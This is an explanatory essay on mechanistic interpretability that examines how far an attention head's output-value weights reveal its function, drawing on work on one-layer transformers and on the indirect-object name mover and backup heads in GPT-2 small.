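# What an attention head's output-value weights can and cannot tell us about what it does

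## The two halves of an attention head, and what "from the weights alone" means

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It carries information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still study, has 144 heads, and larger models have thousands. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, want to know what each head does. They have described a fair number of heads, for example as copying names or turning "Monday" into "Tuesday".

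Each head has two sets of weights. The query-key (QK) circuit determines how strongly a position in the text draws on each earlier position, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head then adds at the later position. Training fixes both, but the OV circuit is much easier to inspect because it is a single matrix that we can study without running the model. The attention pattern that the QK circuit produces is different for every input. This is a reason to try inferring a head's function from its OV circuit alone, and we can use simple arithmetic to see how far that works.

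### From tokens to next-token scores

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. The embedding matrix, W_E, turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a very large one. This vector starts the residual stream at that position, a running total that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. Attention layers, each made of several heads working in parallel, move information between positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the vector at a position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result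 by their sum, so only differences between logits matter.

Since every layer only adds to the stream, the final vector is a sum, and since W_U is linear, the logits are a sum too. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write this sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. A head's term is its direct effect on the logits. The head may also affect them indirectly, because later layers take its output as part of their input, and no single term in the sum shows that indirect effect.

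For each destination position d, an attention head computes a query vector from d's residual stream and a key vector for every source position s up to and including d. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant, is the attention score. A softmax over the sources turns the scores into nonnegative attention weights A(d,s) that sum to one. The head also computes a value vector from each source, averages the value vectors using these weights, and maps the result back into the residual stream.

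Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rearranged these steps. The value and output matrices always act one after the other, so they multiply together into one matrix, W_OV. The query and key matrices likewise combine into W_QK. With r(s) for the residual stream at the source, the head's direct contribution to the logits at d is

**Σ over s of A(d,s) · W_U · W_OV · r(s)**

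Training fixes W_U and W_OV, while the attention weights A(d,s) and the source contents r(s) depend on the text. So does a scale factor that the formula leaves out. A transformer rescales each vector to a standard size (layer normalisation) before a head reads it, and again before the unembedding. Most of this operation is linear and folds into the neighbouring matrices, but the scale factor depends on the vector itself. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a variable reweighting of the terms in the sum, and Ferrando and colleagues note that the operation is linear only if the scale is held constant. The factor is always positive, so it can change the size of a source's contribution but not its sign.

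To make W_OV readable, researchers replace r(s) with a token's embedding. The product W_U · W_OV · W_E is then a table with a column for each possible source token and a row for each possible next token. The column for "red" lists the logits the head would add if it attended only to a position where r(s) was just the embedding of "red". With 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries.

For models with MLP layers, this substitution is slightly inaccurate because a head in a later layer never receives the raw embedding. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, and Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, therefore replace W_E with the effective embedding, which is a token's vector after passing through the first MLP layer. The calculation still uses only the vocabulary and the weights. McDougall and colleagues state that the table is literally true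 when the head attends to a single source and that source contains information about only one token. On real text, both conditions usually fail to some degree.

*Legible-by-Construction* (2026), a proposal for transformers with more transparent internals, treats the attention pattern, rather than the OV circuit, as the readable half of a head. Its argument is that anyone can plot an attention map, while the value vector is a dense list of numbers, none of which has a reason to correspond to anything a person could name. Either half can fairly be called readable. A plotted pattern covers one input at a time, while the OV matrix covers all inputs but has unlabeled axes. The embedding and unembedding supply token names for those axes, but the names suit a head in the middle of a deep model much less well than one that reads tokens and directly influences next-token predictions.

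### Freezing the attention pattern

The two circuits can be studied separately because the attention pattern only mixes vectors across positions, while W_OV transforms the coordinates of each vector in the same way at every position. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which we run a model twice on the same text. We record every head's attention pattern in the first run, then use the recorded patterns in the second run instead of the QK computation. In a model with only attention layers, and ignoring normalisation, the logits in the second run are an exact linear function of the input tokens because the attention weights are now constants. The first run is not linear because its attention weights depend on the tokens, through the query-key product and the softmax, and multiply values that also depend on the tokens.

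*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) froze the attention patterns in an 18-layer model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. It also froze the normalisation scales and replaced the MLP layers with trained stand-ins called transcoders. The paper calls freezing a standard approach, which lets researchers first explain the model's behaviour given the attention patterns and then explain the patterns. Its diagrams of the model's computation did only the first part, capturing the OV circuits and ignoring the QK circuits. The paper reports that this left the diagrams "essentially useless" for many prompts, because the interesting step was where the model attended.

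A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) brought the QK half back into the analysis in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. In their formula, a head's contribution to a connection between two positions is the product of two factors. The first depends on the head's value and output weights and on what is active at the two positions, and the second is the attention between them. If either factor is close to zero, the head contributes little, even if the other is large.

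In models with more than one layer, later heads compute their queries and keys partly from what earlier heads write through their OV circuits. If someone changes a source token while keeping the attention patterns frozen, the calculation captures the change's effect through the OV circuits but misses its effect on attention. A frozen model is therefore exact for the text on which the patterns were recorded, but can be quite wrong for a slightly different text.

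### What the OV circuit settles

Attention weights are non-negative and sum to one, so a head's output is a weighted average of the vectors W_OV · r(s), the OV images of the sources. In *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) showed that the output therefore can never leave the convex hull of the value vectors, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. They criticised softmax for this restriction and proposed a different way to normalise the scores, but the restriction is useful to someone reading weights. Linear maps preserve weighted averages, so the bound still holds after multiplication by the output matrix and by W_U. The amount the head adds to a token's logit therefore lies between the smallest and largest entries for that token among the sources present. The head's effect on the difference between any two logits is bounded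 in the same way.

Suppose the head attends only to the source tokens "red" and "blue" in a text. The first two rows below are an invented OV table, and the last two show what the head writes under two attention patterns.

| What the head attends to | Added to "red" | Added to "blue" | Added to "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "red" | +4 | −2 | −1 |
| Only "blue" | −2 | +4 | −3 |
| 90% "red", 10% "blue" | +3.4 | −1.4 | −1.2 |
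| 10% "red", 90% "blue" | −1.4 | +3.4 | −2.8 |

The first entry in the third row is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−2) = 3.4, and the others follow in the same way. Under the first pattern, the head favours "red" over "blue" by 4.8 logits. If the rest of the model contributed equally to both logits, "red" would be about 120 times as probable as "blue". Under the second pattern, the head favours "blue" by the same amount. The OV circuit is the same in both cases. The table alone shows that this head copies whichever colour it attends to, but not which colour the model will predict. That depends on the scores from the QK circuit, where a score for "red" only 2.2 higher than the score for "blue" gives the 90–10 split.

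When a head attends almost entirely to one position, the average is close to a single column of the table, and that column is a good description of what the head writes. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of a vision model, proves that the output approaches the value from the top-scoring position exponentially fast as the gap between the top score and the others widens. If a head spreads its attention over dozens of positions, no single column describes its output well.

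Both entries in the "green" column are negative, so no attention pattern over these two sources lets the head raise the logit of "green". The head also can't raise "green" relative to "red", because "green" falls behind by 5 logits from one source and by 1 from the other. It can raise "green" relative to "blue", though. In the third row, it lowers "green" by 1.2 and "blue" by 1.4, so "green" gains 0.2 on "blue". Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a claim that a head cannot promote a token must specify which other token it is being compared with.

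All of this holds only for the source contents considered. If the text also contains the token "leaf", with an entry of +5 for "green", and the head splits its attention evenly between "leaf" and "red", the logit of "green" rises by 2. The same problem arises less visibly without a new token. By the tenth layer, the residual stream at the position of "red" also holds whatever earlier heads and MLP layers have written there, perhaps that the word is part of a football club's name, so its OV image is no longer the "red" column.

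Everything a head moves must pass through its value vector, which often has just 64 or 128 dimensions. Whatever the content, the head's output therefore lies in a subspace of at most that many dimensions, and the head cannot write anything outside it. We seldom learn anything interesting about particular tokens from this limit, since most tokens' unembedding directions will overlap the subspace at least a little.

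The bound also applies only to the head's own output. *Settling* (2026) restates the convex-hull result for a standard head but warns against extending it to whole transformers, because later nonlinear layers can turn an average into something that no average of the originals would give. A head that cannot raise "green" directly may therefore still cause a later layer to raise it.

So the OV circuit is better evidence of what a head cannot write than of what it does write. An exception is when the entries for a token have the same sign for every source present. The head must then push that token in that direction, whatever it attends to, because its attention weights sum to one and it cannot abstain. For example, the head in the table lowers "green" by at least 1 under any attention pattern. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) traces the observation that softmax attention "cannot output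 nothing" to a 2023 proposal by Miller.

Elhage and colleagues saw heads attend to the first token of the text when they had nothing to match. That token's value vector is small, so attending to it adds little to the head's output. A table of the head's sources therefore needs a row for the first token. In the baseline model of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), the first token received 46.7% of all attention, averaged over layers. With a gate, which scales the head's output by a factor between zero and one depending on the input, the figure was 4.8%.

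Gates change the argument slightly. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that one common alternative, an extra learned term in the softmax denominator, is equivalent to multiplying ordinary attention weights by a number between zero and one. With such a factor, the head in the table still cannot raise the logit of "green", but it no longer has to lower it. A gate with a separate value for every dimension would weaken the argument more, because the map from source to output would then change with the input.

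The head equation as it stands fits GPT-2, which has no gates, but it does not fit some current models. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), only a quarter of the layers in Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, use full softmax attention, and those layers have a gate. The rest use a form of linear attention that keeps a fixed-size running memory and has no softmax pattern to freeze.

### Three different questions

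People who say they have read a head's function "from the weights" may have answered any of three questions. One is what the head writes if it attends to given content, which they can answer from the OV circuit alone.

Adding the QK weights, still without any text, shows which contents the head is disposed to connect. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) lists several studies that work from weights in this way. In one, researchers used the QK matrices of GPT-2 small's first layer to explain how the model joins fragments of words, without running it. The first layer is the easiest place to do this because the residual stream there contains only embeddings, so the weights determine everything a head could encounter. In later layers, what a head could encounter depends on all the earlier layers.

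Even in the first layer, though, the attention a token receives depends on the other tokens' QK scores as well as its own. In the colour example, "red" outweighed "blue" nine to one. If the text had twenty more tokens, each with the same score as "blue", the weight on "red" would drop from 0.9 to 9/30, or 0.3, although neither circuit had changed. Scores are also hard to compare across destinations, because adding a constant to all the scores of one destination leaves its attention pattern unchanged, and Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to normalise them. In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, as many now do, the score also depends on the positions of the two tokens, a complication that Kamath and colleagues point out for their own method. Together, the two sets of weights give a list of things the head might do, but not how often it does them.

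That requires running the model on actual text, recording A(d,s) and r(s), and computing the contributions. The usual check is mean ablation, in which researchers replace the head's output with its average over a dataset and measure how much worse the predictions get. They often prefer the average to zero because a head nearly always writes something, and later layers may have come to depend on the constant part. Using the average removes only what varies from text to text. Researchers can also ablate part of a head's influence. McDougall and colleagues ablated the direct path from one GPT-2 small head to the logits separately from the indirect paths through later layers, and found that most of the head's effect on the model's loss was direct. Without such a result, an OV table that ends in logits could accurately describe only a minor part of what the head does.

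Unlike the weights, measurements from running the model depend on the choice of text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, a tool for browsing the heads of large models, report that a head's behaviour across ordinary text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". Ablating a head on a few hundred sentences of one type measures what it contributes to sentences of that type, but the head may attend mostly to something else in other text.

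## Copying heads in one-layer models

A head is easiest to read from its weights in the models with a single attention layer and no MLP layers that Elhage and colleagues trained for their 2021 study. These models typically had 12 heads of 64 dimensions each. Each head receives only token embeddings, and its output goes straight to the unembedding. The models add positional information only when computing queries and keys, so it never enters the residual stream or the OV circuit. The OV table is therefore exact for every source token, apart from the positive scale factor of the final normalisation.

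### Multiplying out the paths

A transformer with no attention layers at all can only look at the current token. Its logits are W_U · W_E applied to that token, and the best it can do is to learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. Adding one attention layer gives a product of three steps (embed, attend, unembed), and Elhage and colleagues multiply this product out so that each term is one complete path from tokens to logits. They call this path expansion. If t(s) is a vector with a one in the place of the token at position s and zeros elsewhere, the logits at destination d are

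**W_U · W_E · t(d) + Σ over heads h, Σ over s of A_h(d,s) · W_U · W_OV,h · W_E · t(s)**

The first term is the direct path, which skips the attention layer and still handles bigrams such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Each of the 12 heads adds another term, with its own OV table in the middle.

The same substitution works for the attention scores. Ignoring position, the pre-softmax score between destination d and source s is t(d)ᵀ · W_Eᵀ · W_QK · W_E · t(s). The matrix between the two token vectors again has one row and one column per vocabulary entry, and its entries show how strongly each token attends to each other token.

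An entry in the QK table and an entry in the OV table that share a source token form a skip-trigram, a three-token pattern in which the first token can come any distance before the other two. For example, Elhage and colleagues found "Israel … K" followed by "nes". The QK table gives "K" a high score for attending to "Israel", and the OV column for "Israel" raises the logit of "nes". The pattern makes sense because Israel's parliament is called the Knesset. For entries that look like nonsense, they recommend typing the tokens into a search engine and looking at the autocompletions.

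### Testing for copying

Elhage and colleagues searched the tables for large entries and mostly found copying, in which attending to a token raised the logit of that token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones. They wanted a single number per head that would detect copying without reading billions of entries, and settled on using eigenvalues.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. For an OV table, an eigenvector is a weighted mixture of tokens. If a mixture with positive weights on singular nouns and negative weights on plural ones has a positive eigenvalue, using it as input raises the singular nouns' logits and lowers the plural ones'. A head with many positive eigenvalues therefore tends to raise the logits of the same groups of tokens it receives as input. In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are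 equally common on average, so a strong lean towards positive ones needs an explanation. The calculation takes little compute, because a head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, and one can get them from a 64-by-64 matrix without building the full table.

Researchers usually summarize the eigenvalues by dividing their sum by the sum of their absolute values. This ratio is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and close to 0 for a random matrix. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were clearly copying, and reading the tables gave the same impression. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) later compared the ratio with a copying score based on the heads' behavior when the model ran, and found that the two correlated well in small attention-only models. Other researchers have also used the ratio, including on a small character-level model.

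Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies, though. Elhage and colleagues point out that a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits. A vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, is enough to show how:

| | Attending to A | Attending to B |
|---|---|---|
| Added to A's logit | −1 | −4 |
| Added to B's logit | +2 | +5 |

The diagonal sums to 4 and the determinant is (−1)(5) − (−4)(2) = 3, so the eigenvalues solve λ² − 4λ + 3 = 0, which gives 1 and 3. The copying score is therefore 1, the maximum, yet attending to A lowers A's logit. The head promotes B whichever token it attends to, raising B's logit relative to A's by 3 when it attends to A and by 9 when it attends to B.

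This happens because the eigenvectors, (2, −1) with eigenvalue 1 and (1, −1) with eigenvalue 3, point in nearly the same direction. Token A alone is the first eigenvector minus the second. The matrix leaves the first unchanged and triples the second, so the subtracted part outweighs the first, giving (2, −1) − 3 · (1, −1) = (−1, 2). This could not happen if the eigenvectors were at right angles, but training does not force a head's eigenvectors to be.

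Elhage and colleagues consider two other tests. One looks at the diagonal of the table, which lists each token's effect on its own logit. In their model the diagonal entries leaned strongly positive. This test is related to the eigenvalue test because the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal. In the example both sums are 4, and the average hides the −1. The other test counts how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, or at least has its own logit among the few it raises most, which allows for variants with a capital letter or a leading space. In the example, B passes and A fails.

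Of the three tests, only the ranking test is unaffected by adding the same number to every entry in a column, which leaves the differences between logits, and so the predictions, unchanged. If we add 2 to both entries in A's column, the diagonal becomes +1 and +5, which now suggests copying for both tokens. The eigenvalues become complex, and the copying score falls from 1 to about 0.65.

None of the three settles what counts as copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, but no individual token. This information helps a model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. Elhage and colleagues treat the eigenvalue score as strong evidence of copying, but not proof. That seems right for a whole head, because a high score is unlikely to arise by chance. But a claim about a particular token requires checking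 that token's column.

### What the QK table adds

Most heads in the one-layer model have OV tables that show copying, so copying doesn't distinguish them from one another. The QK tables show that the heads copy selectively. A destination attends mainly to tokens that could plausibly come next, so a head copies a token mainly to places where it would fit. For example, if a text contains "lambda", the model is more likely to write "lambda" again after a dollar sign and a backslash, which is how the Greek letter is written in the typesetting language LaTeX. The OV table alone would show that the head repeats "lambda", but not that it does so in mathematical formulas.

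Some copying appears off the diagonal of the OV table. Tokenizers usually attach the space before a word to the word itself, so " Ralph" may be one token while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". Elhage and colleagues found heads that partly specialise in this situation. At "R", such a head attends to an earlier " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph". In the OV table, this is an entry from " Ralph" to "alph", a fragment of the same word. With the QK entry from "R" to " Ralph", we can see that the head is finishing a name the text has already used.

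In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 still simpler models, transformers with one layer and one head, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.9% of the time on average. Their OV tables only copy. The comparison happens entirely in the QK table, where raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, regardless of the destination token. If we reversed the sign of the attention scores and left the OV table alone, the head would copy the smallest number instead.

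In these models' OV tables, the diagonal entry is not always the largest for numbers below about 7, so attending to a low number may raise some other number's score more. This hardly matters, because the head attends mainly to a low number only if all four numbers in the sequence are low, which Gross and colleagues put at about 0.012% of sequences. One could not learn from the OV table how rarely this happens. With both tables, Gross and colleagues could prove from the weights that the models get, on average, at least 95% of all possible sequences right, using about four million times fewer operations than running every sequence.

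Some one-layer models also have OV tables that look odd unless one knows each head's order of priority among source tokens. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a two-head model that receives two numbers from 1 to 4 and has to output a token assigned to that pair. One head attends to a 2 if there is one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4. It attends to a 1 only when both numbers are 1, so its OV column for 1 promotes the answer for (1, 1) but not the answers for other pairs that contain a 1. The other head has the reverse order of priority. Given a 3 and a 4, the first head attends to the 3 and the second to the 4, and the answer for (3, 4) is the only one that both promote. Each column therefore depends on tokens the head is not attending to, which a list of separate skip-trigrams does not show.

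### "Keep in mind" and "keep at bay"

Reading the two tables together also reveals mistakes in the model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer head's effect on a skip-trigram as roughly a product, f(a,b,c) = f₁(a,b) · f₂(a,c), where a is the source, b the destination and c the output. The first factor comes from the QK circuit and the second from the OV circuit. Neither factor depends on both b and c, so the head cannot adjust its output to the destination.

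Take a head that helps with two English phrases, "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The source is "keep" both times. Suppose "in" gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.6, "at" gives it 0.5, and the OV column for "keep" adds 3 to "mind" and 2 to "bay". These numbers are invented, but any positive ones lead to the same problem:

| Destination | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
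| "at" | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |

The head raises the probability of "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but also of the incorrect "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". It favours "mind" over "bay" even after "at", because the destination token changes the size of both effects but not their order. Different OV entries could reverse the order, but they would reverse it for both destinations, so no choice of entries gets both right. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in their models' heads, but think the benefit to the model overall probably still outweighs them.

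The OV column for "keep" lists "mind" and "bay", and the QK table links "keep" to "in" and "at". Each table looks sensible alone, and the error appears only when they are combined. Someone who looked only at the OV circuit would call this a head for completing phrases with "keep" and would have no reason to suspect that it also promotes "keep at mind".

A whole model can do better than one of its heads. The direct path can favour "bay" after "at" whether or not "keep" came earlier, which would hide some of the head's error. Several heads can also implement a skip-trigram together. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) trained small one-layer models on skip-trigrams that share a source but need different outputs for different destinations. When there were more skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads, and the update advises caution about studying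 any one head in isolation.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains how two heads can do this together. In the phrases above, the first head attends from "in" to itself and raises "mind", whether or not "keep" came earlier. The second head attends to "keep" and writes nothing if "keep" is present; otherwise it attends to "in" and cancels what the first head wrote. Together they raise "mind" after "in" only when "keep" came earlier. Neither OV table contains an entry from "keep" to "mind", and the second head's table, read alone, looks like that of a head that suppresses "mind" after "in". In trained models, each head takes both roles, for different skip-trigrams.

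Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, found a similar division of labour in a different task. The model reads two names, then one of them again, and must output the name that appeared only once. A one-head model learned a clean copying table but still gave each name a probability of about one half. Attention weights are never negative, so a copying head cannot lower a name's score for being repeated. A two-head model was always right. One head added both names, and the other mostly added the right name and subtracted the wrong one. The first head's OV table correctly shows that it copies, but the failed one-head model also had a copying table.

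In larger models too, a single function seems to be spread across several heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained a stand-in for attention layers of an 18-layer model. It was made of many small units, each of which could use the attention patterns of several heads. When every unit was restricted to a single head, two to four times as many units had to be active to reach the same accuracy.

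### Billions of entries, and more than one layer

Elhage and colleagues claim only a limited understanding of even their one-layer models. They compare it to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. The algorithm is no longer mysterious, but the tables are too large for anyone to hold the model in their head. Small entries are hard to interpret, since a head may have a weight of zero for some pattern only because another head already handles it. Large QK entries are hard to rank because scores are not comparable across destinations, so any list of the strongest skip-trigrams depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. The token tables also leave out position, and each one-layer model had a few heads that attended mainly by position, such as one that attended to the current or previous token.

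A second attention layer causes a more serious problem because its heads read everything the first layer wrote as well as the embeddings. On the OV side, path expansion adds a term for each pair of heads, one from each layer, in which the second-layer head moves what the first-layer head has already moved. With 12 heads per layer, there are 144 such terms. Elhage and colleagues removed all of these terms while holding the attention patterns fixed, and found that this had only a small effect in their two-layer model.

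The attention scores changed far more. The query and the key of a second-layer head can each draw on the embedding or on any of the 12 first-layer heads, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 terms for each head's scores. Only one of these is the old token-by-token table, and the rest depend on where the first layer attended, so computing them requires a text.

The two-layer model also has induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If "Dursley" is split into several tokens and has already appeared once, an induction head can complete it from its first token the next time. Induction heads worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the statistics of English could not help. The head finds the token to copy by comparing the current token with the one before the source. A first-layer head carries information about that earlier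 token to the source position, so the second-layer head's own token-by-token QK table does not show the match. Its OV table looks like that of any other copying head, and all the induction heads in the model had strongly positive OV eigenvalues.

The information one layer passes to the next may not resemble tokens at all. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) examined a small model that continues sequences in which a fixed rule of multiplying and adding produces each term from the last. On average, 84% of what the first layer's OV circuits moved lay outside the embedding space. Plots of these circuits did not look like copying, although the analysis suggested that the circuits did copy within the embedding space. MLP layers, which these small attention-only models all lack, make the expansion impossible because they are not linear and cannot be multiplied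 out into a table.

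## The name mover heads of GPT-2 small

In a one-layer model, we know in advance what a head can read. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP layer. A head in layer 9 (counting from zero) reads from positions that nine earlier layers have already written to. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how attention heads in this model carry out one complete task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model is tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters, but researchers still try new methods on this example and have returned to it in several papers from 2026.

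The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, with the names in either order. They measured the logit difference, the indirect object's logit minus the subject's. Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, a difference that makes the indirect object about 35 times as probable as the subject. The indirect object had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

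Their circuit for the task has 26 heads. Early heads detect that "John" occurs twice and record this at the second "John". Heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads (S for subject), carry this information to the last position, "to", where it steers the name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 away from "John". The name mover heads therefore attend to "Mary" and copy it.

### The copy score

Wang and colleagues began at the logits and worked backwards with a technique called path patching. To measure a head's direct effect, they took its output on the same sentence with three unrelated names filled in, substituted that output only on the direct path to the logits, and recorded the change in the logit difference. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered it most. (Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.) At the last position, these heads give the indirect object 0.59 of their attention on average.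 Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads copy whichever name they attend to, and tested the guess on the OV circuit:

1. Run the start of the model on a sentence and take the residual stream at a name, just after the first MLP layer.
2. Multiply this vector by the head's W_OV. The result is what the head would write if it attended only to that name.
3. Apply the final normalisation and the unembedding to get a logit for each of the 50,257 tokens.
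4. Check whether the name is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

The copy score is the percentage of 1,000 samples that pass. All three name movers scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead had a direct effect that lowered the logit difference. Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation for these heads with the sign of W_OV reversed, so a name passed if it was among the five tokens whose logits the head lowered most. For these two heads, 98% of names passed, compared with 12% for an average head. They called the heads negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues later gave a much fuller account of head 10.7.

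The copy score is a looser form of the ranking test that Elhage and colleagues considered for one-layer models, and it has the same strengths. Unlike that test, it isn't calculated from weights alone, because the vector in step 1 includes whatever the first layer's attention heads wrote at that position. It also omits what the layers between the first and the ninth add. The heads' behaviour on full sentences agrees with the score, even though this omission could have made it misleading. Over 500 samples, the more a name mover attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

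### Which name the heads copy

"John" passes the copy test as well as "Mary" does. Suppose a name mover adds c to the logit of any name it attends to fully and doesn't change the other name's logit. Its direct contribution to the logit difference is then c × (attention to "Mary" − attention to "John"). The OV circuit determines c, which is the same for both names in this simplified case. The attention determines the sign of the contribution, and so which name the head favours.

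To see what controls the attention, Wang and colleagues applied path patching to the name movers' queries. They replaced one head's output with its output on the sentence with unrelated names, and froze every other head at its normal output. They recorded the queries the name movers then computed, and reran the original sentence with only those queries changed. Averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences, patching any one of four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) noticeably lowered the logit difference. When they patched all four together, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John".

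These are the S-inhibition heads. From the last position they give the second "John" 0.51 of their attention on average, and what they write there changes the name movers' queries. Wang and colleagues found two kinds of information in it. One is the name itself, which makes the name movers avoid "John" wherever it occurs. The other is the position of the first "John", which makes them avoid that place whatever name stands there. To separate the two, they built altered sentences in which one or both signals were wrong, and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run. An inverted signal points to "Mary" where it should point to "John". The resulting logit differences were:

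| Name signal | Correct position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals inverted, the name movers attended to the first "John" and copied it. The model then preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary", although the name movers' weights were unchanged. The six results nearly fit a sum in which the position signal contributes plus or minus 2.31, and the name signal contributes plus or minus 0.99, or zero if the name is unrelated. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. The position signal seems to encode how far apart the two occurrences of "John" are, because adding words at the start of the sentence made no difference.

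Ordinary text can also mislead the heads. The circuit works by detecting a repeated name, so Wang and colleagues repeated the indirect object too, by inserting a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the subject's second appearance. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the subject above the indirect object in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit, and they did not fully explain why the model fails on them. But the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which is consistent with their account.

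### Backup name movers

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads in layers 9 to 11, which had contributed little before, now wrote the indirect object's name. Wang and colleagues called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers, and noted that the cut-off was arbitrary.

The eight backup heads behaved in several different ways before the ablation. Four acted like weak name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, so they favored neither. Head 11.2 attended more to the subject and copied it, and head 9.7 attended to the second "John" and lowered its logit.

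In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues measured how the contributions shift. They set the name movers' outputs to zero instead of an average, and used only one sentence template for the main experiment. These choices may explain why their drop was 11% rather than 5%. The table shows direct contributions to the logit difference.

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
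| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Gong and colleagues credit the eight backups with preserving the behaviour, but by their own figures the other 133 heads gained slightly more, 1.16 against 1.11. Those 133 include the two negative name movers. Wang and colleagues had already seen both push against the answer less after the ablation, and head 10.7 even began to push towards it. A head that lowers whichever name it attends to can do this without changing its OV circuit, for example by attending more to "John" than to "Mary". McDougall and colleagues found that the backups and the negative heads compensate through different mechanisms.

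The backup heads can be partly identified from the weights. Gong and colleagues searched the intact model for heads that have a high OV copy score and attend to the indirect object from the last position. Of the heads that passed, the three with the largest direct contributions were the three name movers. After leaving out borderline cases, five weak contributors remained, and three of those were among the eight known backups. The other two, 11.1 and 11.6, were new, and the group of five took over some of the work when the name movers were removed. A copying OV circuit and some attention to the right name therefore indicate which heads could act as backups. Head 10.6, a known backup, gives the indirect object 0.29 of its attention in the intact model but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. We could not infer from either figure that it will matter more once other heads fail. To establish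 that, Gong and colleagues had to remove the name movers first and then ablate each remaining head.

Some researchers dispute that the backups switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such heads already oppose the main signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, and that removing the signal simply ends that opposition. They found this proportional relation in seven of the ten heads they could test in the indirect-object circuit. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant heads that become active, but one of their experiments fits the other view well. When they turned the name movers down in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' output rose by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. This rise is nearly linear, whereas the output of backups that switched on only after a failure would have stayed flat at first.

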